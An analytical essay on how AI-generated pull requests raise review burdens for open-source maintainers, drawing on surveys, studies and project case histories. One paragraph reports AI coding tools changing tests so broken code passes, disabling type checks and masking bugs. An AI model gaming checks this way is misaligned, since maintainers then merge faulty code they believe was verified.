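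Curl's maintainers got no rest when the reports improved, either. By May they were receiving more than one report a day, and they had to verify and assess each one and fix any real vulnerability. From 26 October they asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, hoping outsiders would share the work. Stenberg considers the flood of good reports a much harder problem than the slop was.

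## Why reviewing costs more than submitting

Maintainers have to check good pull requests as well as bad ones, just as curl's team does with security reports. An AI agent can write a patch in minutes from a one-sentence request, but someone on the project then has to check whether the request made sense and the code does what it should. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* says that creating a pull request has never been easier, but reviewing one still takes a person about as long as ever.

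In *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, Wiles (2026) says that pull requests used to take contributors a lot of effort. Wiles, who sits on the steering council of the web framework Django, thinks that effort kept the number of pull requests down.

### What a reviewer has to decide

Suppose someone submits a pull request called "Fix leap-year handling" to the calendar library. The maintainer has to settle four questions before merging it, and each takes longer when the code looks right.

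The maintainer first has to check whether the problem is real, which means running the library with the dates in question, seeing whether the answer is wrong, and considering whether any user would run into it. When the sender's own program had crashed on 29 February, the pull request was itself good evidence of a problem. An agent told to look for bugs will also report faults that are possible only in theory. One example is enough to confirm a bug, but ruling one out can mean looking at everything that might call the code. Extra tests don't necessarily help, even if they make a patch look thorough at first glance. *What I Look For in AI Assisted PRs* (2025) lists tests for cases "unlikely to ever happen in practice" among the signs of careless AI use.

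Next, the maintainer has to find out whether the patch fixes the cause of the bug. For example, the library might miscount the days in February, and the patch might correct the date just before it appears on screen. The new test passes and the screen shows the right date, but every other part of the library that relies on the count is still wrong. To notice this, the maintainer has to trace the bad date back to its source, which is most of the work of fixing the bug.

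*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) collects many examples of patches that hide a fault. It draws on 1,154 posts from 12 Reddit threads and three pages of Hacker News search results, found in September 2025 by searching for "AI slop". Developers described AI tools that added a delay to cover up a timing fault, switched off type checking to silence an error, deleted a method instead of repairing it, or changed a test so that broken code would pass. One agent invented external services, and the tests ran against stand-ins it had written for them. Another change ended a security routine early and skipped most of the checks on user permissions.

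After a few experiences like these, a maintainer has to read a test before accepting a pass as evidence, which adds work to the pull requests that CI used to make easier to review.

A patch can fix the right bug and still not fit the project's design. It might add a second function for counting days when one already exists, or change what a public function returns and break other people's programs. Steve Francia, who created Cobra, a library for building command-line tools, argues in *The Maintainer's Dilemma* that evaluating and merging a change is far harder than writing one. The reviewer needs to know the constraints and past debates that shaped the design, and some of these aren't recorded in the code, the comments or the issues.

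Newcomers never knew these things either, but their code often showed it. On Django's forum, a participant in *Limiting PR creation to “verified” contributors/collaborators* complained of patches that look "superficially reasonable" but are far from the project's standard. Without clumsy code as a warning, a maintainer may not discover this until they have read the whole patch.

Maintainers also have to look after the code once a change lands, because outsiders are then "off the hook", as a contributor wrote in *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era* on the forum of the AI software company Modular. This was true before LLMs too, but someone who had spent a weekend learning how the library counts days could often answer a question about it a year later. Someone who only prompted a model probably can't. The maintainer therefore has to understand the patch well enough to repair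 it alone, which takes longer for a longer patch. The *AI policy* of Icechunk, a data-storage project, warns contributors that a large change shifts the burden from them to the reviewer.

In the posts that Baltes and colleagues read, reviewers resented this shift. One felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Another complained that colleagues used reviewers to do the critical thinking and supply the next prompt. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. At half an hour per pull request, each reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day on reviews.

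These posts catalogue well how review gets slower, but they can't show how often it happens. The researchers acknowledge that their search phrase favoured people who were already annoyed, and they warn that specific faults may disappear as the tools improve. Many of the quoted complaints are also about colleagues at work, where reviewers are paid.

### When a review pays for itself

A simple calculation shows why some maintainers no longer want pull requests that they would once have welcomed. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements:

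net value of a review = *p* × *b* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the maintainer merges the patch, *b* is how many minutes of work a merged patch saves the maintainer, and *c* is how many minutes the review takes.

Suppose the maintainer would need two hours to write the leap-year fix and half an hour to review somebody else's, so *b* is 120 and *c* is 30. If the maintainer merges half of such pull requests, each review saves an average of 0.5 × 120 − 30 = 30 minutes. If the maintainer merges only one in five, each review loses an average of 6 minutes, since 0.2 × 120 − 30 = −6. The break-even point is one in four. A project can therefore go from gaining time to losing it just by receiving more patches it doesn't want, even if its reviewers work as fast as before and the good patches are no worse.

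At the merge rate of under 1% that Raskin and colleagues found for pull requests flagged as slop, the average loss would be more than 29 minutes. That assumes each review takes half an hour, but a maintainer can reject the worst patches much faster. If it takes three minutes to recognise a bad patch and 30 to review a good one, then even with one in five merged, the average review takes 8.4 minutes and saves 24, a net gain of almost 16 minutes. A low merge rate does the most harm when bad patches look good enough to need a full review, which is why plausible code matters so much to the complaint.

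If the maintainer's own AI can produce the leap-year fix in 20 minutes, including the maintainer's checks, then *b* falls from 120 to 20. Reviewing a submitted patch now takes 10 minutes longer than making another, so the maintainer loses time even on a patch they are certain to merge. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the query engine Apache DataFusion, similarly wrote on a mailing list in early 2026 that reviewers were more efficient when they used the LLM tools directly.

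This is plausible, since maintainers know what to ask for and where the model is likely to go wrong. But the result depends on maintainers checking their own AI's work faster than a stranger's. If both checks take half an hour, *b* can't be lower than 30, and a patch that is certain to be good at least breaks even.

The calculation also leaves out some benefits and drawbacks that are hard to measure in minutes. A rejected patch may still alert the maintainer to a real bug, and a first-time contributor may return with better work, but every merged patch adds code to maintain.

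### How a small shortfall becomes a long queue

Even when each review is worth doing, a project may not have time for all of them. Suppose its maintainers can review 10 pull requests a week and 12 arrive. After a year, the backlog is 104 pull requests. If the maintainers review them in order, a new contributor then waits more than ten weeks for a first reply. An extra week of work by the whole team would clear only ten pull requests, which is how much the backlog grows in five weeks.

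Real queues don't grow quite so steadily, because contributors give up and maintainers close old requests. They also grow without AI. When Francia wrote *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, Cobra had 118 open pull requests, and he hadn't meaningfully reviewed any of them in months. Some requests across his projects had waited for years. He felt especially guilty about the careful ones, because they deserved an honest review that he had no time to give.

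AI can make such a shortfall much worse, as Francia accidentally found out. He set an AI agent called Jules to work on two of his smaller projects before going on a cruise. By the time he got home, it had opened more than 120 pull requests containing about five different changes. Jules apparently couldn't see its own open requests, so it found the same problems every day and submitted the fixes again. The problems were real, but every fix needed some correction, and Francia had to confirm that each duplicate was a duplicate before closing it. A better tool would avoid submitting duplicates, but it wouldn't have given him more time to review the five changes.

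GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) says that the time needed to review the additional contributions has, in many cases, risen faster than the number of maintainers.

### Unpaid work and burnout

The claim that most maintainers are unpaid usually comes from surveys by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers and so has an interest in the subject. According to Grams, in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*, more than 400 maintainers answered the third survey in mid-2024. Sixty percent called themselves unpaid hobbyists, the same share as in the previous survey. This group included 44% of all respondents who would have liked some money and 16% who didn't want any. Only 12% of respondents earned most or all of their income from maintaining projects.

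The survey's finding that 61% of unpaid maintainers worked alone, compared with 26% of paid ones, may matter more for the review queue. An unpaid maintainer working alone would spend five hours of free time a week reviewing ten pull requests if each took half an hour.

In the same survey, 60% of maintainers had quit or considered quitting, Grams reported in *Almost half of maintainers feel underappreciated and like the work is thankless*. heise online's *Many open source maintainers quit* breaks this down into 22% who had quit and 38% who were thinking about it.

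The related figure of 44% for burnout is a share of the maintainers who had quit or considered quitting, not of all maintainers. It comes from Tidelift's previous survey, which Grams dates to late 2022 in *Maintainer burnout is real*. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 58% of respondents had quit or considered quitting, and that 44% of this group gave burnout as a reason. That is about a quarter of all respondents. More of the group cited other priorities in life and work (54%) or a loss of interest (51%).

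Tidelift collected these answers before there were many LLM-generated pull requests, so they don't show the effect of those pull requests. The share of maintainers who had quit or considered quitting stayed between 58% and 60% from 2021 to 2024. The surveys do support the unnamed maintainer's remark that unpaid projects were already a heavy burden before AI.

More recent figures come from a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, which Red Hat funded (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*). Respondents estimated that about one in four incoming pull requests was low-quality or AI-generated, rising to almost a third in projects with more than 50 contributors (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). When asked about AI-assisted work, maintainers of these large projects worried most about burnout, while those of smaller projects were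 more worried about code quality. The sample is small and the percentages are respondents' impressions, but the answers fit a February post, cited by Raskin and colleagues, in which Rémi Verschelde of the game engine Godot called AI slop pull requests "increasingly draining and demoralizing" for the project's maintainers.

Large projects report the most slop, but the unpaid maintainers in Tidelift's survey mostly work alone, presumably on smaller projects. The hobbyist with an endless queue whom the unnamed maintainer describes certainly exists, but the projects with the longest queues aren't always the ones with the least support.

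### Apache DataFusion in late 2026

DataFusion, which Lamb helps to maintain, is one of the best-documented cases of a pull request queue growing faster than maintainers can clear it. It is a query engine, the part of a database that works out how to find the data a user has asked for, so mistakes in it can produce wrong answers without anybody noticing. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that about 300 pull requests were open during the summer. The number climbed sharply in the autumn and reached 500 by mid-October. If the climb began in early September, about 30 more pull requests were arriving each week than the project was merging or closing. The number of accounts opening their first DataFusion pull request each month more than tripled between June and October.

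Lamb used to feel that he owed a review to any stranger who had cared enough to learn the software, the programming language and the project's procedures. Then, in September, one account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Several accounts had sent pull requests to more than 20 projects within 30 days, and some had submitted over 500 altogether. Lamb concluded that these people could hardly have looked at what they were sending, and that he was giving their code more attention than they were.

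In October, Lamb (2026) had described the effect on his own work in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*. Many pull requests came with long descriptions of the code and very little about the problem. When he commented, he often got what looked like unedited AI output within minutes. Meanwhile, long-standing contributors waited weeks for his reviews, and larger improvements to the engine progressed more slowly than he wanted. He admitted that this was partly because he tends to start too many things at once.

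The surge in pull requests also caused delays before review began. DataFusion runs its CI tests on servers it shares with other Apache Software Foundation projects. These tests used to start within a minute or two, but on some days in the autumn they took more than seven hours to start. Even careful contributors with one-line fixes had to wait.

The project responded with several changes to its rules:

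- People without write access can have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts. Apache DataFusion's contributor guide explains that the number of open requests "now far exceeds our review capacity".
- Agents may open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight.
- A script labels accounts that submit unusually many pull requests. Maintainers close these requests sooner if the sender ignores review comments or answers with unedited agent output.
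- Tests on outsiders' changes now run in their own forks, using their own GitHub allowance. The project runs the full tests only before a merge.

Moving the tests brought their run time back down to minutes. The other rules are meant to make the sender do more of the choosing. Someone with ten patches has to decide which three matter most, which at least requires looking at them. The guide also advises splitting any change of more than 500 lines, because reviewers struggle to find enough uninterrupted time for a large one.

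Lamb also began to ask for changes much more often, even after somebody else had approved a pull request. One patch started with more than 1,200 changed lines, while the merged version had 191 and made clear what behavior would change. Another shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164 after he asked the author to read the patch's comments and rewrite them in their own words. Both patches improved, but they took several rounds of review, and getting the first down to 191 lines took Lamb more time.

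On 1 December the number of open pull requests was still climbing, and Lamb didn't expect that to change. He now prioritises people who use DataFusion, have contributed before, already have another contributor's approval, or have a GitHub account with a reasonable history. He realises this makes it harder for newcomers to build the record they need.

It is hard to say how much of the growth came from AI. Lamb thinks most of the new pull requests were almost certainly AI-generated, but he is judging by how they look and how fast they arrive. Growing popularity would also attract more first-time authors, though one of them wouldn't normally send 12 patches in an evening.

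### Do better models remove the cost?

Maintainers spend much of their review time on patches that look better than they are. If models wrote sound patches and other models checked them, a review that now takes a maintainer half an hour might take a few minutes.

The maintainer of SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal programs, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives now involve AI (de Icaza, 2026, *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*). He writes that early AI fixes were completely wrong or covered up the symptoms of deeper bugs, but that over the past year they have mostly landed "in the right ballpark". He used to get bug reports that he might deal with on a quiet evening, and now the reports come with a draft solution.

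Before reading a patch line by line, de Icaza has both Claude and ChatGPT review it. They regularly find design flaws and rare side effects that would take him hours to trace. He pays for this himself and passes the findings on to the contributor, or finishes the patch if the contributor has disappeared.

De Icaza's work on SwiftTerm shows that an expert with good tools can make AI-written pull requests worth having. It is less clear that other projects can do the same, and de Icaza acknowledges that projects with a few already overstretched core maintainers face a separate problem. He also believes that every pull request reflects a real difficulty some user has had. That may be true of SwiftTerm, but some of the people who sent Lamb pull requests seemed to have told an agent to find bugs in open-source projects. The two maintainers disagree less than it seems, since Lamb prioritizes pull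 requests from users for much the same reason.

A rule against AI code lets a maintainer reject a patch in a minute, but it also excludes some patches that would have been worth the half hour of review. De Icaza offered Godot a small fix that his team had already tested in production, and Godot turned it down because he had disclosed how he used AI. His team has 60 to 80 such improvements in its own copy of the engine.

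Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, goes further than de Icaza. He argued in a May panel discussion, *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (2026), that AI is at least as good at reviewing code as at writing it. He would have an AI review each pull request and send comments to the contributor, who corrects the code and resubmits it. After a few rounds, either the patch is good or the system rejects it. A maintainer sees the patch only after this process and decides whether it belongs in the project, which Pennarun considers the fun part of the job.

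This would deal with many patches that don't work or fix only a symptom. Bailey Pumfleet of Cal.com, who shared the stage, pointed out that different models give different reviews of the same pull request, so an AI's approval depends partly on which model a project uses. Pennarun said that few maintainers had set up such a process. Using AI in review has since become more common. In the Linux Foundation survey, three in four maintainers used AI to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic.

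The cloud company Vercel has built a more complete version of this for its AI SDK, a toolkit for adding AI models to software. By late June 2026, the project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests, according to *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026). Vercel responded with agents that each do one job, such as reproducing a bug, writing a fix or reviewing a fix.

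On 24 July, for instance, a user asked for a way to exclude certain websites when a model searches the web. One agent classified the request as a new feature. Another wrote a small test to confirm that the feature didn't exist, then wrote a specification. A third wrote the code and ran a live search to check that it couldn't reach a blocked site. A review agent then rated the risks as low, and Lars Grammel read the evidence and the code before merging the change.

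After four weeks, the agents were writing 25% to 35% of the project's merged pull requests. Open issues fell from 1,022 to 844, a drop of about 17%. Grammel and Dodds don't say what happened to the 800 pull requests, and Vercel sells the services the agents run on. But the results show that a well-funded team can reduce a backlog of issues while a person still approves every change.

In a video quoted in MacManus's *PRs NOT Welcome* (2026), Grammel suggested that projects use their own agents and not necessarily trust the community, because this can shorten review. A team knows how its own agent has performed on similar bugs, but not how a stranger's has. MacManus reports that tldraw's maintainers also prefer their own agents to outside code. At the web framework Astro, agents reproduce a reported bug, suggest a fix, and ask the person who reported it to confirm that the fix works, all before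 a maintainer looks at it.

Lamb accepts that AI reviews are useful, but he still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" and solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. He notes that people write such code too. His best example is a series of patches to the way DataFusion plans subqueries (queries nested inside other queries). Different contributors had each added a special case for some new query, and each patch led to more bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting the patches and began to design a general solution. A reviewer, whether a person or a model, could easily have found that any one patch did what its author intended, but the mistake was to keep adding patches.

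Lamb has also noticed maintainers approving pull requests, seemingly only because an agent approved them. This is quick only because nobody has decided whether the project should have the code. He therefore now reviews pull requests that others have approved, so some of the time his colleagues save becomes extra work for him.

For projects without enough reviewers, a flawed review may be better than none. Francia planned to try AI review on Afero, another of his libraries, which had 55 open pull requests. He thought an answer from an AI within a day might be more respectful than never answering. He still expected to decide himself what belongs in the project.

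Better AI models make a stranger's patch quicker to review but also less valuable, because the maintainer could use AI to write it instead. In the Linux Foundation survey, people who used AI said it cut their review time by more than 40%, although the savings shrank on harder work and about one in five developers said it slowed them down on the most complex tasks. A 40% saving would reduce the half-hour review in the earlier calculation to 18 minutes. If a merged patch still saves two hours, a project that merges one in five would gain 6 minutes per review instead of losing 6. But if the maintainer's own AI could produce the patch in 20 minutes, the project would have to merge nine out of ten to break even. The patches still worth reviewing are those a maintainer couldn't easily reproduce, such as de Icaza's production-tested fixes.

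Faster review can also attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied projects that adopted Copilot Reviewer, an AI reviewer GitHub introduced in February 2025. Maintainers handled people's pull requests faster, but at first received many more. Submissions by people later declined, while those by bots stayed high and took longer to merge. The paper concluded that the AI reviewer increased the maintenance burden overall.

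Most of those bots were simple programs for routine tasks, and AI agents opened only 1.7% of the pull requests, so the finding that bots' work was handled more slowly may not apply to agents. The initial rush of submissions from people is more relevant to maintainers' hopes for AI review. At the hypothetical project with 12 arrivals a week, cutting the time per review by 40% would raise weekly capacity from 10 reviews to between 16 and 17, and the queue would start to shrink. If the quicker replies brought in another five pull requests a week, the queue would grow again.

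## How much the queues have grown

DataFusion's queue clearly grew in 2026, but Lamb could only estimate by eye how much of the growth came from AI. One project is also weak evidence about thousands of others. To test the unnamed maintainer's first premise, that LLM-generated pull requests are multiplying, we need counts from many projects, starting before most contributors used AI.

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) provide such counts up to December 2025 in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*. The title refers to denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic. Stenberg compared curl's bug reports to these attacks. The researchers found more pull requests than expected in 2025 and a lower chance of acceptance, but the increase in pull requests was modest, and very little of it came from people who contributed only once.

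### Forecasting 2025

The researchers first read complaints in 12 blog posts, 24 Reddit threads and 13 discussions on a mailing list for open-source mentors. The most common theme was the volume of AI-generated submissions. Because the complaints clustered in 2025, the researchers took January 2025 as the start of the surge.

They then chose projects from a directory that points newcomers to easy first tasks. They kept those with at least 5,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), at least 100 contributions a year and no long gaps in activity. That left 294 projects, including Kubernetes, Elasticsearch and Grafana. Between January 2023 and December 2025, these projects received 1,224,374 pull requests and 822,133 issues from almost 357,000 contributors, not counting accounts whose names marked them as bots.

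To estimate what 2025 would have looked like without the surge, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the usual weekly level and variation of each measure in 2023 and 2024. They then used it to forecast each week of 2025 and compared the forecasts with what happened. Their figures imply a forecast of about 7,650 pull requests a week across all the projects, but about 8,170 arrived.

| Difference from forecast, 2025 | Pull requests per week | Merge rate | Issues per week | Share of issues completed |
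|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contributors | +6.80% (about 520) | −1.06% | −8.12% (about 431) | −3.40% |
| Recurring contributors | +6.91% (about 497) | −3.45% | −12.40% (about 453) | −8.09% |
| One-time contributors | +5.84% (about 25) | −18.18% | +4.00% (about 58) | −10.30% |

All the percentages are relative to the forecast, so a merge rate of 45% against a forecast of 50% would appear as −10%. Under the model, every difference has at least a 99% probability of being real, except the rise in issues from one-time contributors, which may be chance.

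An extra 520 pull requests a week adds up to about 27,000 over the year. If they were spread evenly, each project would get fewer than two extra a week, on top of the 26 it would have received anyway. Reviewing the extra ones at half an hour each would take less than an hour a week. That is far from a denial-of-service attack, but a project that could only just keep up with 26 a week would have about 90 pull requests waiting by the end of the year. Afroz and colleagues counted how many pull requests arrived, not how many were open at any time, so their results don't show how often such backlogs formed.

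### Who sent the extra pull requests

Recurring contributors sent about 497 of the 520 extra weekly pull requests, and one-time contributors sent about 25. (The figures add up to slightly more than 520 because the researchers forecast each group separately.) An average project therefore got one extra pull request from a one-time contributor every twelve weeks. Pull requests from the two groups grew at similar rates, but one-time contributors sent only about one in twenty to begin with.

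Strangers may still be partly responsible. Afroz and colleagues defined a one-time contributor as someone who submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a project, and counted everyone else as recurring. The recurring group therefore includes salaried core developers and long-time volunteers, but also anyone who sends a project several careless patches in one evening. The account that opened 12 pull requests at DataFusion in under three hours would count as recurring.

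Still, some of the growth probably came from inside the projects. The researchers give the example of Kibana, a data visualization tool made by the company Elastic, which received an average of 303 pull requests a week in 2023, 364 in 2024 and 545 in 2025. Kibana alone accounts for about a third of the extra pull requests in the whole sample if it would otherwise have stayed at its 2024 level, or about a fifth if it would have grown by another 20%, as it did in 2024.

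Elastic's own employees presumably open many of Kibana's pull requests, and their colleagues review them on paid time. More code from people who know a project can still create a backlog, but the unnamed maintainer described a different problem.

### More pull requests or worse ones?

The rise in volume was too small to explain most of the complaints, so a fall in quality may matter more. The merge rate is the closest proxy for quality in the data, and it fell most for one-time contributors. Their rate was roughly 40%, compared with a forecast of roughly 50%. It was 18.18% below the forecast, or about nine percentage points.

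Projects merged about 13% fewer pull requests from one-time contributors than the forecast implied, even though these contributors sent more. The number left unmerged rose by around 50 a week across the sample. If the merge rate had held steady, the rise would have been only about 12 a week, so the lower merge rate added many more fruitless reviews than the higher volume did.

Reviewing strangers' code can still save time at a 40% merge rate. In the earlier illustration, where a review takes half an hour and a merged patch saves two hours, the average review would save a net 18 minutes instead of 30.

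Across all contributors, projects received 6.80% more pull requests than forecast. The merge rate was 1.06% lower than forecast, but projects still merged nearly 6% more pull requests. Maintainers therefore accepted most of the extra work.

The merge rates in the table are inconsistent, though. Recurring contributors' merge rate fell by 3.45% and one-time contributors' by much more, yet the overall rate fell by only 1.06%. Since the mix of contributors hardly changed, the two group results imply an overall fall of about 4%. This can happen because each measure has its own forecast, and the forecasts need not be consistent with each other. The mismatch makes the 1.06% figure look less precise than its two decimal places suggest, but even with a 4% fall, projects would still have merged slightly more pull requests than forecast.

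A merge rate can also fall without the code getting worse. Maintainers who are short of time leave sound patches unmerged, and some have become quicker to reject anything that looks machine-made. Several contributors with AI tools may race to fix the same easy issue, and the project can merge only one of their patches even if all of them are good. When the researchers collected their data in 2026, maintainers had had years to deal with a pull request from 2023 but only months for one from December 2025.

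### How much of this was AI?

Afroz and colleagues did not try to detect whether a person or an AI agent had written the code, so their results can't be used to estimate how many of the pull requests were LLM-generated or how often maintainers merged those. The extra 520 a week is the difference between the forecast and the actual number, and it can include pull requests written by hand.

The researchers also had no comparison group of similar projects that AI hadn't reached, since AI tools had spread throughout open source by 2025. Anything else that changed that year could therefore have contributed to the gap. For example, more than 36 million developers joined GitHub in the year to August 2025, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* (2025), and some of them would have sent pull requests with or without AI.

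The researchers used a placebo test to check whether their method finds surges where there shouldn't be any. They moved the dividing line back to January 2024 and ran the overall analysis again. The test found nothing unusual for pull requests, which makes the 2025 pull request results more convincing. But it found significant changes for issues, so issue numbers had already begun to shift before the supposed surge.

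That makes the issue results hard to interpret. The researchers had predicted that AI would increase the number of issues, but the number fell by 8.12%. They suggest that AI affected pull requests first because coding assistants matured before the agents that scan code and write bug reports. As evidence, they point out that the number of issues rebounded sharply towards the end of 2025, just as the share of issues completed fell fastest.

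The decline might also have occurred because users ask an AI for help instead of opening an issue, as Koren and colleagues' model would suggest. But the whole decline came from recurring contributors, not from the one-time visitors who most resemble ordinary users. Because the placebo test failed, neither explanation has much support.

AI is still the most likely cause of at least part of the increase in pull requests. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* used GitHub's records of who used its AI coding assistant, Copilot, and found that Copilot use raised a project's code contributions by 5.9%. The two studies measured different things, so the similarity to 6.80% may be a coincidence. But the result shows that an effect of roughly that size is possible.

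The 2025 figure may be too low, because the researchers removed accounts with names such as "-bot", including any AI agents that used such names. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out other causes, but elsewhere in the paper they call the same results causal evidence of a structural, ecosystem-wide problem. A forecast for 294 popular projects can't support that claim.

### What maintainers reported in 2026

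The data from Afroz and colleagues seem to stop just before the worst of the growth, judging by the counts of labelled slop and DataFusion's backlog. The broadest evidence from maintainers for 2026 is the survey behind the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026), by Sam Boysel and Anni Lai.

The Linux Foundation recruited the 234 respondents through its newsletters, its social media and partners including Red Hat, Rudra reported, so they are not a random sample. The questionnaire, *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, was open to contributors and maintainers whether or not they used AI. It took 15 to 20 minutes and came with a discount on the foundation's courses. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more willing to spend that time, though they could include enthusiasts as well as critics.

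The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reports that 59% of maintainers said contributions had increased since the rise of generative AI. Among maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors, the share was 69%. These percentages don't show how large the increases were, since a maintainer who received one more pull request a month would give the same answer as one who received a hundred more.

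Among maintainers of large projects, 64% said that AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews, according to *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, a blog post by Carter, the foundation's head of research. Burnout was their top concern, at 63%, but the quality of contributions followed at 60%, and a gap that small could be due to chance.

The survey's best-known figure, that 25% of incoming pull requests are slop, is an average of guesses by 111 respondents. The Linux Foundation calls it an estimate in its announcement but states it as fact on the report's web page.

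Published descriptions of the question also differ, so it is unclear exactly what the respondents were estimating. Carter describes the quarter as low-quality, AI-generated submissions. Zorz describes it as pull requests that are low-quality *or* AI-generated, which would include good patches made with AI. De Icaza, who finds most AI fixes for SwiftTerm roughly right, might answer "hardly any" to the narrower question and "80%" to the wider one.

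Even on the narrower reading, one survey can't show that quality has fallen without an earlier answer to the same question to compare the 25% with. Maintainers received poor pull requests long before LLMs. In the forecast by Afroz and colleagues, about half of one-time contributors' pull requests would have gone unmerged in 2025 even without a surge.

### GitHub's platform-wide figures

GitHub's data show that developers merged an average of 43.2 million pull requests a month across the site in the year to August 2025, 23% more than the year before. GitHub (2026) reported in *An update on GitHub availability* that the monthly figure had peaked at 90 million by April 2026.

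Vladimir Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, wrote that post to apologise for two technical failures, one of which undid changes that projects had already merged. He said GitHub had started work in October 2025 on increasing its capacity tenfold, but by February had realised it needed to design for thirty times its current scale. He attributed this need mainly to AI agents, whose use in software development had accelerated sharply since the second half of December.

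GitHub's annual report on site activity, *Octoverse* (2026), covers the year to 30 September 2026. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that developers merged 1.3 billion pull requests in that year, up from 402 million two years earlier. No month up to March had exceeded 90 million, so the months from April to September must have averaged at least 127 million.

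The share of pull requests first drafted by an agent rose from 17% in March to more than 40% in September. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts the number of agent-drafted pull requests in September at 110 million, roughly six times the March figure. This suggests that the total number of new pull requests rose from about 108 million in March to as many as 275 million in September.

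Pull requests that GitHub did not trace to an agent also grew on these figures, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. GitHub can count only the agents it detects, so some of these probably came from agents. It noticed that activity picked up around June, when models and agent tools were improving, but didn't attribute the increase to any one cause.

These totals don't measure the length of maintainers' queues. They generally include private repositories, where companies keep their own code and a developer may well review what their own agent produced. A merged pull request has also left the queue, so a record number of merges doesn't show that maintainers fell behind.

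GitHub's agent figures also include pull requests where an agent wrote the first draft and a developer then rewrote it, tested it and took responsibility for it. GitHub has a commercial interest in agents, and it published the figures on the day it launched Copilot Fusion, a system that picks AI models for each step of a coding task (Constantin, 2026, *GitHub Universe*).

The figures for public code are closer to what open-source maintainers deal with, and they also show rapid growth. Rojas reports that contributions to public open-source projects more than doubled in a year, to 2.5 billion. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* counts pushes and pull requests that developers in one economy sent to public repositories in another, and reports 16% more in the first quarter of 2026 than in the last quarter of 2025. Growth at that rate would add about 80% in a year. But pushes come from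 people with write access, so this measure mixes strangers' proposals with the work of established contributors.

None of these figures measures quality. The closest is the share of pull requests that changed more than one file, which was 87% for those started by agents and 79% for those with no detected agent. Rojas takes the gap to mean more work for reviewers, but it is modest, and a change to several files can still be short.

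In its February post, GitHub treated volume and quality as separate problems, saying contributions had grown "potentially to unmanageable levels" even without AI slop. That fits the 2025 data, in which recurring contributors opened most of the extra pull requests and projects merged more than forecast. The number of open pull requests in each project over time would show most clearly whether queues are growing. Lamb published this data for DataFusion.

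## Reciprocity between contributors, maintainers and users

Maintainers might put up with longer queues of pull requests if the people submitting them gave something back. The unnamed maintainer believes that open source depends partly on this reciprocity and that AI is weakening it. But people use "reciprocity" for at least three arrangements in open source, and AI doesn't affect them all in the same way.

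Direct reciprocity is an exchange between two people. For example, a maintainer spends half an hour reviewing a stranger's leap-year fix and gets a better calendar library in return.

In generalised reciprocity, people pass help on to others instead of returning it to whoever helped them. For example, a maintainer whose first patch someone once corrected now corrects beginners' patches and hopes that some of them will later do the same. A beginner who takes the help and disappears does little harm if enough others stay.

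Copyleft licences such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) make some reciprocity a legal requirement. Anyone who distributes a changed version of GPL software must offer the recipients its source code under the same licence. But a company that only uses its changes internally can keep them private, and one that distributes its version needn't send the changes to the original maintainer. No licence obliges anyone to submit or review a pull request, so the complaint about queues concerns only the unwritten kinds of reciprocity.

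### Raymond's gift culture

In *Homesteading the Noosphere*, the classic account of why people give software away, the programmer Eric Raymond (1998) described open-source programmers as a gift culture whose members "compete for prestige by giving time, energy, and creativity away". Riley, in *Not Quite a Gift Culture*, quotes Raymond's explanation that such cultures arise from abundance. When people have plenty of the necessities, there is little point in trading or giving orders, and status comes from what a person gives away. Raymond saw the same pattern in show business and among the very rich.

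Raymond's givers are rewarded by their peers, not necessarily by the people who use their code. *Gift vs. Reputation in OSS*, a reply to Raymond, objects that people apply "gift culture" to everything from almsgiving to communism, and reserves the term for systems of reciprocal exchange. A bank that runs the calendar library for years without thanking its author owes the author something if a gift calls for a return gift, but not if the reward is prestige, which comes from other programmers.

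Generated patches cause problems on either view. Prestige works as a reward only if others can tell that the gift took skill or effort, and AI makes both easy to fake. Afroz and colleagues quote a Reddit user who blamed a tough job market for giving people an "incentive to farm GitHub contributions for resumes". Raymond's explanation also depends on abundance. Code is more abundant than ever, but reviewers' time isn't, so someone who submits a patch that takes half an hour to check is requesting time as much as giving code.

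### What reviewers used to get back

According to the argument that AI breaks reciprocity, a stranger once had to spend an evening learning how a library worked before sending a patch, and that effort was decent evidence that they cared about the project and might return. The maintainer reviewed the patch carefully in exchange, even when writing the fix alone would have been quicker, because the newcomer might learn enough to send better patches or eventually review other people's. A generated patch needs the same review, but its sender hasn't made that effort to learn the library. This is why Lamb stopped feeling that he owed every stranger a review.

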